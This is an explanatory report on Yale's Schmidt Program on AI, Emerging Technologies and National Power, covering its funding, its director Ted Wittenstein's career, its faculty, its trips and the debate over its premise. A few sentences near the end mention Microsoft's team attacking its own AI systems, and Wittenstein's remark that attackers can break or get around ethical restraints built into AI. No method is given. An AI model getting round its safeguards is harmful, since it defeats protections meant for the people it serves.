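# Who leads Yale's Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power

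## What is the Schmidt Program, and where does it sit within Yale?

The Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power is a teaching and events program at the Jackson School of Global Affairs, Yale University's professional school of international affairs. It brings together students from law, policy, science and engineering to study how AI and other new technologies affect relations between states. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy Schmidt funded the program with a $15.3 million gift in December 2021. Its director is Edward (Ted) Wittenstein, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat who lectures at the school.

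### The gift and its donors

The $15.3 million figure comes from *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex* (Wallach, 2022), an opinion article for Fortune. Wendell Wallach, a technology ethicist affiliated with Yale since 2001, objected to the program's name and had spoken with Wittenstein about the grant. The money went to the Jackson Institute for Global Affairs, which became the Jackson School in 2022.

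Schmidt Futures (2021), the Schmidts' philanthropic venture, told its supporters in a year-end letter that the couple had backed the program to advance "multidisciplinary research and learning on the impact of AI on society", and that the program would begin in fall 2022. Announcing another AI initiative in 2022, Schmidt Futures wrote that the couple had "established" the Yale program in December. Both dates fit if the Schmidts made the gift in December 2021 and Yale planned to open the program in fall 2022. Neither Wallach nor Schmidt Futures explains how Yale divides the money between salaries, travel and research, or how many years it has to last.

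Yale's provost announced in August 2024 that the university would spend more than $150 million on AI, about ten times the Schmidts' gift. Yale Daily News reported that the money would buy graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing), widen access to AI tools, and support research, teaching and collaboration between fields. This university-wide commitment is separate from the Schmidt Program, which is older and much narrower.

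Eric Schmidt joined Google in 2001, was chief executive until 2011, and stayed on as executive chairman and technical adviser. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress chartered and which produced a 756-page report. When the commission finished its work in October 2021, Schmidt backed its staff to continue outside government, as Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. Its successor is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that Schmidt founded and chairs. SCSP's stated mission is to make recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI changes the country's security, economy and society.

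The gift to Yale followed two months later. In its 2022 announcement, Schmidt Futures mentioned SCSP and the Yale program one after the other as examples of the couple's giving to AI research, so the donors evidently saw the two as related.

### What "national power" means

National power is a state's ability to get what it wants from others by military, economic, technological or diplomatic means. Its traditional sources are physical. Morgan (2026) reports in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* that Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, lists territory, armies, oil, ships and steel, and argues that states now also compete to control data, knowledge and algorithms.

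Computing capacity is one of the newer ingredients of national power. A company needs data centers full of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity to train an advanced AI model and run it for millions of users. A state with all of this on its own soil can use the resulting models in its armed forces, intelligence agencies and industry. It can also decide which other countries may buy the chips or rent the machines, and countries that depend on these imports have to bargain for them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have spent two years studying this shift of great-power competition toward electricity and computing, and Regan (2026), in *Powering the Future*, describes power grids, data centers and supply chains as determining factors behind AI.

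A state can also add to its national power by recruiting skilled people. *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is a full record of a 2024 visit to Taipei in which a Yale student raised this with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Tang described the "gold card", which offers foreign experts three years of residency, an open work permit, health care for their families and tax incentives. The ministry had noticed that many open-source programmers lacked the required salaries or degrees, so it opened the card to people who could show at least eight years of public contributions to the internet's shared software and knowledge. Tang spoke of millions of attempted cyberattacks on Taiwan every day, which suggests how valuable experienced programmers are to its government.

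### From the program up to the dean

The Schmidt Program is part of International Security Studies (ISS), which also runs Yale's Grand Strategy program. ISS is part of the Jackson School, whose dean is James Levinsohn.

The evidence that the Schmidt Program sits within ISS is good, because someone who spoke for ISS described the arrangement in public. The historian Odd Arne Westad introduced the Yale visitors to Tang at the Taipei meeting, which archive.tw's *Conversation with Yale University delegation* (2024) dates to 13 March 2024. Westad called ISS the group's "organizational framework" and described the AI and cybersecurity program, headed by Wittenstein, as one of its most active. *Global Challenges, Global Solutions*, an interview with Wittenstein in the Yale student magazine The Politic, describes the same arrangement. In its introduction, he oversees ISS at the Jackson School, and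 the Schmidt Program is part of ISS, alongside work on diplomatic history, grand strategy and global security.

ISS has not always been part of the school. In May 2021 the Jackson Institute planned to absorb it, according to Security Magazine's *Yale to launch new International Leadership Center (ILC)* (2021), and Yale Daily News later reported that the institute had done so. Yale was therefore already moving ISS into the institute seven months before the Schmidts' gift to it. Levinsohn spoke for the school as dean in August 2024, and his name still heads the school's notes for September and October 2026 in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson school of global affairs* (2026).

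Westad and The Politic describe which body contains which, but not who appoints the program's director, who approves its budget, or whether the director reports to the dean directly or through ISS. A dean normally answers for everything inside a school, so it is reasonable to assume that Levinsohn answers for this program, but no one has documented that.

The Schmidt Program's place in ISS is well supported for 2023 and 2024. For later years, its place in the Jackson School is secure, but the role of ISS is less certain. The *Yale University, Jackson School of Global Affairs, graduate admissions viewbook*, which dates from after the fall 2024 intake, lists the program among the school's own centers and initiatives and omits ISS. It is more likely that the school simplified the list for applicants than that the program moved out from under ISS, because the list also omits Grand Strategy, which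 was still active and took 22 students for 2025 from more than 170 applicants.

### The Blue Center is a separate body

A newcomer could easily mistake the Jackson School's Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment, which the school announced in August 2024, for the Schmidt Program or its parent. The center covers national defense, diplomacy, intelligence and international economic relations. Like the Schmidt Program, it is concerned with "the elements of national power", in the words of *Jackson School launches Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment* (2024), from APSIA, the association of professional schools of international affairs. AI also came up at the launch, where Casey King, a senior lecturer who works on AI and large datasets, predicted that the center would be central to a change in how governments analyze data.

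The center's funding and management are different, however. Neal Blue, who graduated from Yale College in 1957, paid for the center with a gift that supports professorships, senior fellows, student fellowships and research. Three Jackson professors oversee it as a board of faculty directors: the economist Lorenzo Caliendo, the historian David Engerman and the political scientist Jennifer Gandhi. Phil Kaplan, who had advised the US Treasury on terrorist financing and financial crime, became its first executive director. He still held the post in 2025, when he commented in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson school of global affairs* on the center's partnership with the Munich Security Conference. APSIA's description of the center's management does not include Wittenstein.

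Both the Blue Center and the Schmidt Program could be described as "Yale's national security center," so readers who see that phrase need to check which one it refers to. For example, Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson school of global affairs* (2025) reported that in fall 2025 the Blue Center brought in Timothy Haugh, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to teach a small seminar on intelligence and the cyber domain. The Schmidt Program could as easily have offered a seminar on that subject.

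### What there is to run

The center of the program is a course with the same name, which Wittenstein teaches over two terms. Yale University lists it as a graduate seminar that meets on Thursday afternoons, with guest scholars and practitioners. After an introduction to AI and its open research problems, the class works through seven topics:

- lethal autonomous weapons and the nature of conflict
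- disinformation and the future of democracy
- competition and conflict between the United States and China
- AI ethics and safety
- AI governance
- nanotechnology and quantum computing
- development in outer space

In Taipei, Wittenstein explained to Tang why the program teaches students from different fields together. Students of law and policy need enough technical fluency to judge the technology, and many science and engineering students want to know more about law, policy, business and ethics. The program also helped develop a weekly Digital Ethics Workshop with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who came to Yale as founding director of its Digital Ethics Center.

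Travel is a visible part of the program's work. In March 2024, a delegation of students and faculty went to Beijing, where they discussed AI and cyber issues with students mainly from Renmin University, and then to Taiwan. The Jackson School counts the Renmin dialogue as a Schmidt Program activity. The group in Taipei extended slightly beyond the program. Westad called it a joint group and said some members belonged to Grand Strategy.

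Wittenstein steered the conversation with Tang toward disinformation, because Taiwan had just held a presidential election and the United States was about to hold one. Tang explained "prebunking", which means showing people a manipulation technique before they encounter it. Tang had done this by circulating a deepfake of Tang's own face with an explanation of how to make one. A student of global affairs and statistics asked whether generative AI was a new kind of threat or more of the old one. Tang thought it was new, because a scammer no longer needs to know the victim's language or culture. A computer science undergraduate asked about the future of open-source research. According to *Yale Delegation Visits the College of Computer Science, NYCU* (杜, 2024), the delegation also visited the chip companies TSMC and MediaTek and, on 15 March, a computer science faculty in Taiwan. The TSMC visit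 was especially relevant to a program about technology and state power, because much of the world's advanced chip production depends on that company.

The admissions viewbook gives the example of Claudia Wilson, who had worked for a consulting firm in Melbourne. She took the course, joined the dialogue in China and graduated with a master's degree in 2024. She then became a senior policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy in Washington.

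In January 2025 the class went to San Francisco and Silicon Valley to discuss what AI means for statecraft and to visit what Yale SF, San Francisco's Yale alumni group, called "frontier AI and tech companies." The group did not name the companies. Its notice, *Tech & Global Affairs*, invited members to meet the students and faculty at a law firm's office on the evening of 9 January, at an event led by Wittenstein.

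That same month, students connected with the program worked on a team that was helping Connecticut legislators draft rules for AI. The Chief Executive Leadership Institute at Yale's School of Management ran the team, which spent several weeks compiling an overview of existing AI regulation and writing recommendations suited to the state. Yale Alumni Magazine named two members, Dan Kent, a Jackson master's student, and Delia Reyes, a business student, under the heading "Schmidt students". The wording leaves it unclear whether both belonged to the program or only Reyes did.

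Examples from 2026 are hard to find. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes*, an index of the Jackson School's news, has no heading for the Schmidt Program in any issue from January to August 2026, though it has one for a Blue Center session on "grey-zone threats" (hostile acts short of open war). The September and October notes mention AI governance as a subject at a conference in Bologna that the school's leaders attended, but they don't mention the program. This is only weak evidence that the program has gone quiet, because the index also has no heading for the trip to Taiwan or the visit to San Francisco, which both took place in years when the program was plainly busy.

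## Who directs the program, and what is his background?

Ted Wittenstein directs the Schmidt Program. He is a senior lecturer at the Jackson School with two Yale degrees, and he worked in US intelligence and at the State Department before going to law school. His title at the program is "director", which is easy to get wrong because he was also executive director of two other Yale bodies, and writers often introduced him by one of those posts.

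### His titles in order of date

In March 2015 ChinaFile (2015), an online magazine about China, listed Wittenstein as a lecturer who also ran the Johnson Center for the Study of American Diplomacy, which Yale built around Henry Kissinger's papers. His title was executive director, and the Aspen Institute's *Edward Wittenstein*, an undated speaker's biography, adds that he was the first to hold that post.

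By September 2021, Wittenstein was also executive director of ISS, whose director was Westad (Yale Daily News, 2021). Wallach gave him the same title in February 2022 when describing their conversation about the Schmidts' grant. The program had a donor and a name by then but had not yet opened, which may be why Wittenstein spoke for it as an officer of ISS.

The interview in The Politic is undated, but Wittenstein mentions GPT-4, so it took place in March 2023 or later. The magazine introduced him as executive director of the Johnson Center and gave him no separate title at the Schmidt Program, which he oversaw as part of ISS. Yale Daily News' *‘Henry’s inner circle’* (2023), a December article on Kissinger's ties to the university, shortened his title to "director of the Johnson Center". Westad told Audrey Tang in March 2024 that Wittenstein headed the AI program. For the alumni event in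 January 2025, Yale SF billed him as "Schmidt Program Director and Yale Professor", though "Professor" is a loose description, since his rank is lecturer or senior lecturer.

AcademicJobs' *Rate My Professor Edward Wittenstein*, a profile on a recruitment site, has the fullest list of his posts. It lists him as a senior lecturer who directs the Schmidt Program, co-directs the Johnson Center and the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, and was executive director of ISS until August 2024. A third-party profile is weak evidence, but this one is detailed and agrees with the better sources where they overlap. ScholarLink's *Dr. Edward Wittenstein*, a profile for people applying to graduate school, also says that he directs the program. It is less trustworthy because it calls him "Dr." when his known degrees are a bachelor's and a law degree.

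None of these sources calls Wittenstein executive director of the Schmidt Program. Anyone who uses that title has probably carried it over from the Johnson Center or ISS. Wallach's article could easily lead to this mistake, because it gives Wittenstein's ISS title in the same sentence as the Schmidt grant. This explanation is an inference, and Yale may have used the longer title somewhere, but "director" is safer.

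AcademicJobs is the only source for the August 2024 date of ISS's closure. ISS is missing from the Jackson School's later admissions viewbook, and a closure would explain that better than a shortened list would. If ISS did close, it is the Schmidt Program's former parent, and the program now reports to the Jackson School in some other way.

### Yale College and the Iraq inquiry

Wittenstein graduated from Yale College in 2004 with a degree in ethics, politics and economics, according to AcademicJobs. But he told The Politic that he was "more STEM-oriented" and had no particular interest in global affairs until the attacks of 11 September 2001, when students around him began looking for ways into public service. He found that a technical background was useful for analyzing nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

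Wittenstein also joined the Grand Strategy program. Its students first met Kissinger in fall 2003, when thirty of them went to New York. Wittenstein told the Yale Daily News that Kissinger, then 80, impressed him by questioning students about their research and seemed to enjoy people who disagreed with him.

Wittenstein's first documented job after college was with the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into how well US intelligence agencies tracked weapons of mass destruction abroad. The commission's *Biographical Information for Commissioners and List of Commission Staff* lists him as "Intelligence Professional & Special Assistant to the General Counsel". The general counsel was Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer who had earlier been general counsel of the National Security Agency. The Politic calls Wittenstein an "intelligence policy analyst", which fits the first half of his official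 title but leaves out his work for Baker.

He cannot have worked for the commission much longer than a year, because he graduated in 2004 and it closed its office on 27 May 2005, according to the WMD Commission's *About the Commission*. The staff list doesn't show which parts of the inquiry he worked on, so the findings indicate the setting of his first job but can't be credited to him personally.

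### What the WMD Commission found

President George W. Bush created the commission by executive order on 6 February 2004. The United States had invaded Iraq the year before on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and searchers had not found them. Bush asked the commission to assess whether American intelligence agencies had the authority, organization, training and resources to give timely warning of such weapons anywhere in the world. The WMD Commission (2005) therefore devoted chapters to Libya, al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, Iran and North Korea as well as Iraq.

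Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge appointed by Ronald Reagan, led the inquiry. Richard Levin, then president of Yale, was also a commissioner. The commissioners and their staff interviewed hundreds of people and reviewed thousands of documents. The WMD Commission reported "unfettered access" to everything the agencies had used to reach their judgments on Iraq, including articles from the President's Daily Brief, the secret summary the president receives each morning.

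Their conclusion was blunt. In its letter to Bush of 31 March 2005, the WMD Commission (2005) wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It gave three main causes:

- The agencies had failed to collect good information about Iraq's programs.
- Analysts had made serious errors with the information they did have.
- The agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis was assumption.

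Two cases illustrate these errors. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, relying almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American officers did not interview him until after the war. The agencies also took a purchase of aluminum tubes as a sign that Iraq was building centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Policymakers who read only the conclusions could not tell how little evidence supported them.

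The daily briefings made this worse. The commissioners found that the briefings' attention-grabbing headlines and repeated use of doubtful data overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. A president who read the same weak claim on several mornings could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. In its view, analysts had told the president what they believed, and they were wrong. But the commission could not settle whether political leaders had exaggerated what the analysts gave them, because Bush had not asked it to examine how his administration used the intelligence.

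Beyond Iraq, the agencies had some solid successes, which the commission attributed largely to inventive intelligence collection and cooperation between agencies. But they still knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programs of many dangerous adversaries, and less about those adversaries' intentions. The Arms Control Association noted that the problem extended to North Korea and Iran.

That June, Bush accepted 69 of the commission's 74 recommendations. Many were organizational. The commission wanted the president to back the new Director of National Intelligence, who had to integrate fifteen separate agencies, against resistance from the CIA and the Defense Department. It also wanted the FBI to combine its intelligence work in a single service. It recommended that policymakers press analysts "to explain how much they don't know" and ask what alternatives might also be true. It argued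 that such sharp questioning was a necessary part of intelligence work, not political interference.

### What he says he learned

Wittenstein told The Politic that his formative experiences in intelligence came in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. Asked how intelligence work was changing, he said that good analysts still have to see the world from different vantage points, challenge their own assumptions and state clearly how confident they are in their conclusions.

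Wittenstein didn't present these as lessons from the commission, but they match its findings closely. The commission found that the agencies had failed to question an assumption about Iraq or tell their readers that it was an assumption. His emphasis was slightly different, though. The commission told policymakers to question analysts harder, while he spoke of the analyst's need to reach officials who are short of time or "don't want to hear bad or conflicting news".

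He linked his early career more directly to his teaching, saying he had always tried to bring that background into the classroom. His aim was to give policy students technical fluency, the same aim he described to Tang in Taipei.

He also thinks the analyst's main problem has changed since the Iraq war. The commission blamed a shortage of good information, but Wittenstein said there is now too much. For example, he could follow the war in Ukraine on his phone in detail that fifteen years earlier would have required access to classified imagery and field reports. Analysts therefore have to ask what secret collection adds to what anyone can find. They also need contacts in companies and universities, which have much of the expertise on new technology.

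### The rest of his government career

After the commission, Wittenstein worked at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which the commission had just urged the president to strengthen, and then at the State Department. He returned to Yale for law school and graduated in 2012. An American law degree normally takes three years, so his time in government probably ended around 2009. The public biographies don't give his job titles at either agency or describe any State Department work that would explain why The Politic calls him a former diplomat.

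It is less clear when he worked at the Defense Department. ChinaFile, the Aspen Institute and AcademicJobs all list that job first, before the commission, but give no date. Their wording is so similar that they probably draw on one text, so their agreement on the order is little stronger as evidence than a single source. If the order is chronological, he worked there before or just after he finished college, perhaps briefly. The Politic's account of his career goes straight from Yale College to the commission without mentioning the Defense Department.

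### The Johnson Center

Kissinger, national security adviser and secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, gave Yale about one million documents and objects in 2011, after roughly six months of talks. Charles B. Johnson, a Yale graduate who had already donated to Grand Strategy, gave the money to establish the center, which Yale placed in the Jackson Institute, Yale Daily News reported at the time. The center encourages research and teaching on American foreign policy, using Kissinger's papers and other Yale library collections. It also brings practitioners to campus as Kissinger Senior Fellows and hosts visiting scholars who write about the history of diplomacy.

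Wittenstein probably took charge around 2012. The center held its third annual conference with Kissinger in 2014, so the series began around the time Wittenstein finished law school. He told the Yale Daily News that the conference was meant to maintain Kissinger's connection to the campus and "keep him in touch with students".

Some people at Yale did not want that connection. Kissinger's critics hold him responsible for many thousands of civilian deaths, above all through the secret bombing of Cambodia and his support for Indonesia's invasion of East Timor. Protesters interrupted him in at least one year. The Jackson Institute told only selected students about the 2014 conference beforehand and asked them to keep it confidential. After Kissinger's death in November 2023, Stanley Heller, a Yale graduate and peace campaigner, called on the university to rename or renounce the fellowship. John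 Lewis Gaddis, a historian who helped found Grand Strategy, answered such criticism by saying that an archive exists so that scholars can reach their own conclusions.

The center is also linked to the Schmidt Program's donor through Kissinger, who wrote *The Age of A.I.* with Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

### His teaching and the Cyber Leadership Forum

Apart from the Schmidt Program's two-term course, Wittenstein teaches mostly on intelligence and security. In fall 2025 he taught "Intelligence, Espionage, and American Foreign Policy", an undergraduate seminar on the history, practice and future of US intelligence. A teaching fellow on the course writes in *Teaching* that its topics included covert action and the craft of analysis. AcademicJobs also lists a course on outer space and global security, and one on computer science and global affairs that he offers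 jointly with the computer science department. ScholarLink lists another on cybersecurity and cyberwarfare.

Wittenstein came to emerging technology through cybersecurity, before the Schmidt gift. He edited the report of the 2018 Yale Cyber Leadership Forum with the law professor Oona Hathaway and the legal scholar Ido Kilovaty. The forum was a two-day meeting that April for lawyers, technologists, business people and academics. Hathaway, Kilovaty and Wittenstein (2018) wrote in *Bridging the Divide* that people with legal, technical and business expertise too often don't interact, which had made it difficult to solve cyber problems effectively. The Schmidt Program gives much the same reason for mixing law, policy, science and engineering students.

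The forum covered how to measure cyber risk, which legal and technical tools can reduce it, what companies should do, and which threats were emerging. A working group on risk decided that most companies don't need to express their cyber risk in money, except to persuade senior executives to pay for security or to decide how much insurance to buy. Otherwise, they can set priorities with a scale of high, medium and low plus a technical assessment of how likely an attack is. Another group favored public security ratings for household devices that connect to the internet, but agreed that regulation would still be necessary because buyers may choose a cheap, insecure device whose failure harms somebody else.

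In one part of a live hacking demonstration, an audience member submitted a secret message through a web form, and the demonstrators recovered it by exploiting a flaw in the server's processor for which a fix already existed. Hathaway and colleagues concluded from this that many attacks are easy to prevent and that education neglects them. They wrote that even students who want to work on cyber policy often lack basic technical knowledge, so teachers have to cover that before policy.

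The report summarizes a group discussion in which participants did not always agree, so it may not reflect Wittenstein's own opinions. It is better evidence of how his field has shifted. In 2018, AI had one short heading in the report's part on emerging threats, next to digitization and big data. Less than four years later, Yale accepted the Schmidts' gift for a program with AI first in its name.

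## Who else oversees, teaches in or advises the program?

As director of ISS, Odd Arne Westad, a historian of international affairs, was the senior figure above Wittenstein until at least March 2024. Several former officials and Yale scholars have traveled, taught or organized events with Wittenstein, but none has a documented post in the Schmidt Program. Yale names only Wittenstein as a teacher of the program's course, and no one has reported a successor to him as director.

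The best evidence about these people is the transcript of the delegation's March 2024 meeting with Audrey Tang, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, because Westad asked the faculty members there to introduce themselves. Andrew Makridis, David Rank and Karman Lucero introduced themselves with the faculty, as did Westad and Wittenstein. What they said about their own jobs is good evidence, but their presence on the trip is much weaker evidence of a tie to the Schmidt Program, because the delegation also included people from Grand Strategy and Westad presented it as a group from ISS.

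### Westad's role

Westad told Tang that the Schmidt Program had become one of ISS's "key programs" because more and more students and faculty were interested in AI and cybersecurity. He didn't claim to run the program, and soon handed the discussion to Wittenstein.

Westad was director of ISS and Wittenstein was executive director, a title that usually goes to the person who manages an organization day to day. Wittenstein therefore helped manage the body that oversaw his own program, and Westad was probably the only person at ISS senior to him. Levinsohn, as dean, was above them both.

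Westad came to this role as a historian of great powers, especially in East Asia. *Odd Arne Westad*, a biography published by the European scholarly academy Academia Europaea, says he was born in Norway in 1960 and earned his doctorate in history at the University of North Carolina in 1990. He and Michael Cox set up LSE IDEAS, a center for diplomacy and strategy at the London School of Economics, in 2008. He moved to a chair in US-Asia relations at Harvard in 2014 and to Yale in 2019. He speaks Mandarin and has been a guest professor at Peking University since 2016. The biography mentions no work on computing or AI.

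### Who has led ISS

The historian Paul Kennedy founded ISS in 1988 to connect Yale's historians and political scientists who studied international security. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro became its director in 2017, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2017). Yale Daily News' *Nuno Monteiro, associate professor of political science, has died* describes him as a previous director, so he had left the post before his death in May 2021. Westad must have taken over between his arrival at Yale in 2019 and September 2021, when Yale Daily News identified him as director.

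That was just before ISS joined the Jackson Institute, on 1 October 2021. Westad said one of his goals for the coming year was to bring in faculty with security-related expertise who had not traditionally worked with ISS. Wittenstein cited Catherine Panter-Brick, a professor of anthropology, health and global affairs, as an example, and said the pandemic had shown that "softer" security issues were central to the field. ISS was therefore already broadening its focus when the Schmidts made their gift that December.

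Westad was still director in fall 2022, when the American Academy in Berlin hosted him as a distinguished visitor, and he spoke for ISS in Taipei in March 2024. There is no sign of him in the post after that. AcademicJobs dates the closure of ISS to August 2024. Academia Europaea's biography of Westad, last changed in October 2025, lists him as director of the Grand Strategy program and co-director of the Johnson Center and doesn't mention ISS. No one has reported a new director, so it is more likely that ISS closed with Westad as its last head than that he simply stepped down.

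The Jackson School launched its Blue Center in the same month as the reported closure, and the center may have been meant to take over some of ISS's work. In 2021 Levinsohn said that ISS would play a key role in international security and diplomacy, one of the new school's four main areas. In 2024 he described a similar ambition for the Blue Center, saying it would help make the school one of the country's leading places to study "security and statecraft", as APSIA reported. However, APSIA's announcement doesn't mention ISS or say that Westad would help run the center.

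Wittenstein kept the Schmidt Program whether or not ISS closed. Yale SF still called him its director for the alumni event in January 2025, five months after the reported closure, and an article from spring 2026 still referred to the program as his. His relationship with Westad probably changed, because if ISS has closed, Westad no longer has a documented position above him. The two are now co-directors of the Johnson Center, according to their biographies. Westad remains on the Jackson faculty, and Yale Alumni Magazine included his book *The Coming Storm*, on the rivalry that led to the great wars of the 20th century, in the school's notes for September and October 2026.

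### The other faculty in Taipei

Andrew Makridis had the most senior government career of the three. He told Tang that he was a fellow at the Jackson School, taught an intelligence class, and had "just retired" after 38 years in the US government. His former employer, which he didn't name, was the CIA. In August 2018, Gina Haspel, then the agency's director, announced that he would be its chief operating officer, which CBS News' *CIA Director Gina Haspel announces new leadership picks* described as the agency's number three role. He held the job for four years and retired at the end of 2022, according to *Andrew Makridis*, his contributor biography on The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

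Haspel (2018), in *DCIA Message to the Workforce*, set out his earlier career. Makridis studied aerospace engineering and then computer science, spent two summers at the CIA as a graduate fellow, and joined in 1986. John Brennan, one of Haspel's predecessors, later asked him to set up the agency's center on weapons and counterproliferation, and he became its first head. The Cipher Brief adds that he worked on, and then led, technical analysis of strategic weapons and space capabilities in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. (From 1986 to 2022 is only 36 years, so he may be counting from his time as a graduate fellow.)

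Makridis was President Bush's intelligence briefer from December 2001 to February 2004, a period that includes the invasion of Iraq. The WMD Commission, where Wittenstein had his first documented job, later criticized the daily briefings Bush received on Iraq. That criticism concerned the written articles, and it would be unfair to treat it as a finding about Makridis, because Haspel's message doesn't describe what he told Bush. But students of intelligence at the Jackson School could learn about the same failure from both Makridis, who briefed the president, and Wittenstein, who worked for the inquiry.

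Makridis plainly has relevant expertise, but he may no longer teach in the program. In Taipei he asked Tang how an open society could protect itself from Chinese "cognitive warfare", and observed that Chinese officials say "reunification" as if they were fixing something. He described his fellowship as one at the Jackson School and did not mention a post in the Schmidt Program. Yale's list of fall graduate courses at the school, which appears to be for 2025, does not include him as an instructor, though he may teach in the spring or teach undergraduates.

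David Rank said he had been an American diplomat for about 30 years, with six assignments in Taiwan and mainland China. Two were at the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of an embassy because the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with the island. He didn't mention a post at Yale. He asked Tang whether Taiwan was inventing its own defenses against disinformation or borrowing them, and how it tested them before an election. Tang answered that the government develops them year-round to fight fraud, for example by requiring digital signatures on investment advertisements, then reuses them at election time.

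Karman Lucero was a fellow at the Paul Tsai China Center, which is part of Yale Law School, not the school that houses the Schmidt Program. He studied how governments regulate technology and how China controls information within its borders. He asked what role a government should play in questions of truth and free speech, given Tang's view that official debunking makes people more distrustful. Tang recommended working through institutions that all sides regard as neutral, such as Taiwan's national academy, and suggested that public libraries or public radio might do the same in the United States.

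### Teachers, guests and staff

The guests who join Wittenstein in the program's course come "from across the university", but Yale's description doesn't identify them.

Not everyone who teaches AI at the Jackson School is part of the Schmidt Program. William King, for instance, teaches an introduction to AI that runs from Alan Turing to ChatGPT and covers its use in national defense, climate policy and government. He also teaches programming to policy students who have never written code. Both courses serve the program's aim of making policy students technically fluent, but Yale doesn't list either as part of it.

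Visiting speakers have an even looser connection, since a visit doesn't make them advisers or fellows. Wittenstein told The Politic that "we" had hosted Ram Kumar of Microsoft on campus the day before their interview. Kumar ran a team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find out how an outsider might exploit them.

There is no public record of an advisory board for the Schmidt Program, and no complete public list of its staff and fellows. Yale SF's notice inviting alumni to meet the program's "faculty & students" named only Wittenstein. He presumably has administrative help with booking speakers and organizing trips to Beijing, Taipei and San Francisco, but it is not known who provides it, how many people are involved, or whether they work for the program or are shared with the rest of the school.

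### Floridi, Hathaway and Feigenbaum

Yale professors Luciano Floridi, Oona Hathaway and Joan Feigenbaum have worked with the program or its director on specific projects, but this work does not make them program staff.

Of the three, only Floridi has a documented tie to the program by name. Wittenstein mentioned their Digital Ethics Workshop when The Politic asked how to program ethics into an AI system. He said the problems include choosing a code of ethics, building it into the machine, and stopping people from getting around it. The workshop was meant to examine such questions. Wittenstein welcomed Floridi as a new colleague at the university, not as a recruit to the program. It isn't clear whether the program or Floridi's Digital Ethics Center pays for the workshop, or whether it still meets.

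Hathaway's documented link is to Wittenstein and predates the program. She directed the 2018 Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, and the two edited its report together. Hathaway and colleagues list the forum's partners as Yale's Center for Global Legal Challenges, the university's Office of International Affairs and the consulting firm McKinsey. The Hewlett Foundation provided much of the forum's support, more than three years before the Schmidts' gift. AcademicJobs now lists Wittenstein as co-director of the forum and a visiting fellow at the law school's Center for Global Legal Challenges. It doesn't name the other co-director, who may still be Hathaway.

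Feigenbaum also has ties to the 2018 forum, which drew on a course about the law and technology of cyber conflict that she had taught with Hathaway and Scott Shapiro. The law school and the computer science department ran that course jointly. She now teaches "Topics in Computer Science and Global Affairs" with Wittenstein. It covers problems such as ransomware, cyber espionage and intellectual property theft, which better technology can't solve without legal, political or cultural change. The course is meant to prepare graduate students to do research on these problems, and Yale recommends that they already know some cryptography, networking and databases. This makes it more technical than the Schmidt Program's own course, which begins with an introduction to AI.

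## What do its leaders mean by AI as national power, and who objects?

Wittenstein talks about AI mainly as a danger to the United States. He worries that a rival will surprise the country, that attackers will turn its own systems against it, and that soldiers will act on machine analysis they can't question. Wendell Wallach objects to the program's premise. He thinks a university program named for national power and funded by Eric Schmidt has already taken a side. A forum that Wittenstein organized in April 2026 offers some evidence on both positions.

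The main source for Wittenstein's views is his interview with The Politic, probably from 2023, since he treated GPT-4 as one of the latest advances. He didn't define national power there or in Taipei the following year, so readers have to infer what he means from the risks he chose to discuss.

### A neutral tool in an unstable rivalry

Wittenstein, when asked to define AI, said that nobody can, because a computer scientist, a cognitive scientist, an ethicist and a lawyer would all answer differently. He described it as "highly sophisticated information processing, towards the frontier of autonomy". He said his class also discusses whether machines should be measured against human ability, and what "artificial" will mean if biologists learn to program living cells.

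He called AI "value neutral" and dual use, meaning that people can use the same tool to help or to harm. He said developers should build in ethical restraints and users should behave responsibly. He didn't expect this to stop everyone, since a determined attacker will break the restraints or build a tool without them.

Audrey Tang gave the delegation a reason to doubt that all technology is neutral in this way. In the transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang sorted technologies by whether they favor attack or defense, and remarked that masks have no offensive use. Tang wanted governments to invest heavily in defensive technologies and publish the results. If Tang is right, a government can make the world safer by choosing what to fund. But Tang also supported part of Wittenstein's argument, saying that as it gets easier to train a model to follow a community's values, it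 gets equally easy to train one for abuse.

Wittenstein's most immediate worry was disinformation, because language models could write human-looking text in bulk and tailor it to a reader's social media profile. By March 2024 Tang was describing a more advanced method, published by researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It could adjust a video's caption or intonation to persuade each viewer, using the viewer's own phone to do the computing. Tang said China was not using the method yet.

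Wittenstein advises government analysts to draw on the expertise of private companies, but he didn't raise the potential conflict of interest in the interview. Some of the companies that explain the technology to the government also sell it to them, so they have an interest in how officials see the threat.

He wants the United States to avoid "strategic surprise", which means discovering too late that an adversary has gained an important capability, so he would make understanding China's progress in AI a top priority. He said China had openly expressed a wish to use these tools for disinformation and to control narratives at home and abroad. He added that misuse could come from anywhere and that he wasn't recommending a focus on one country.

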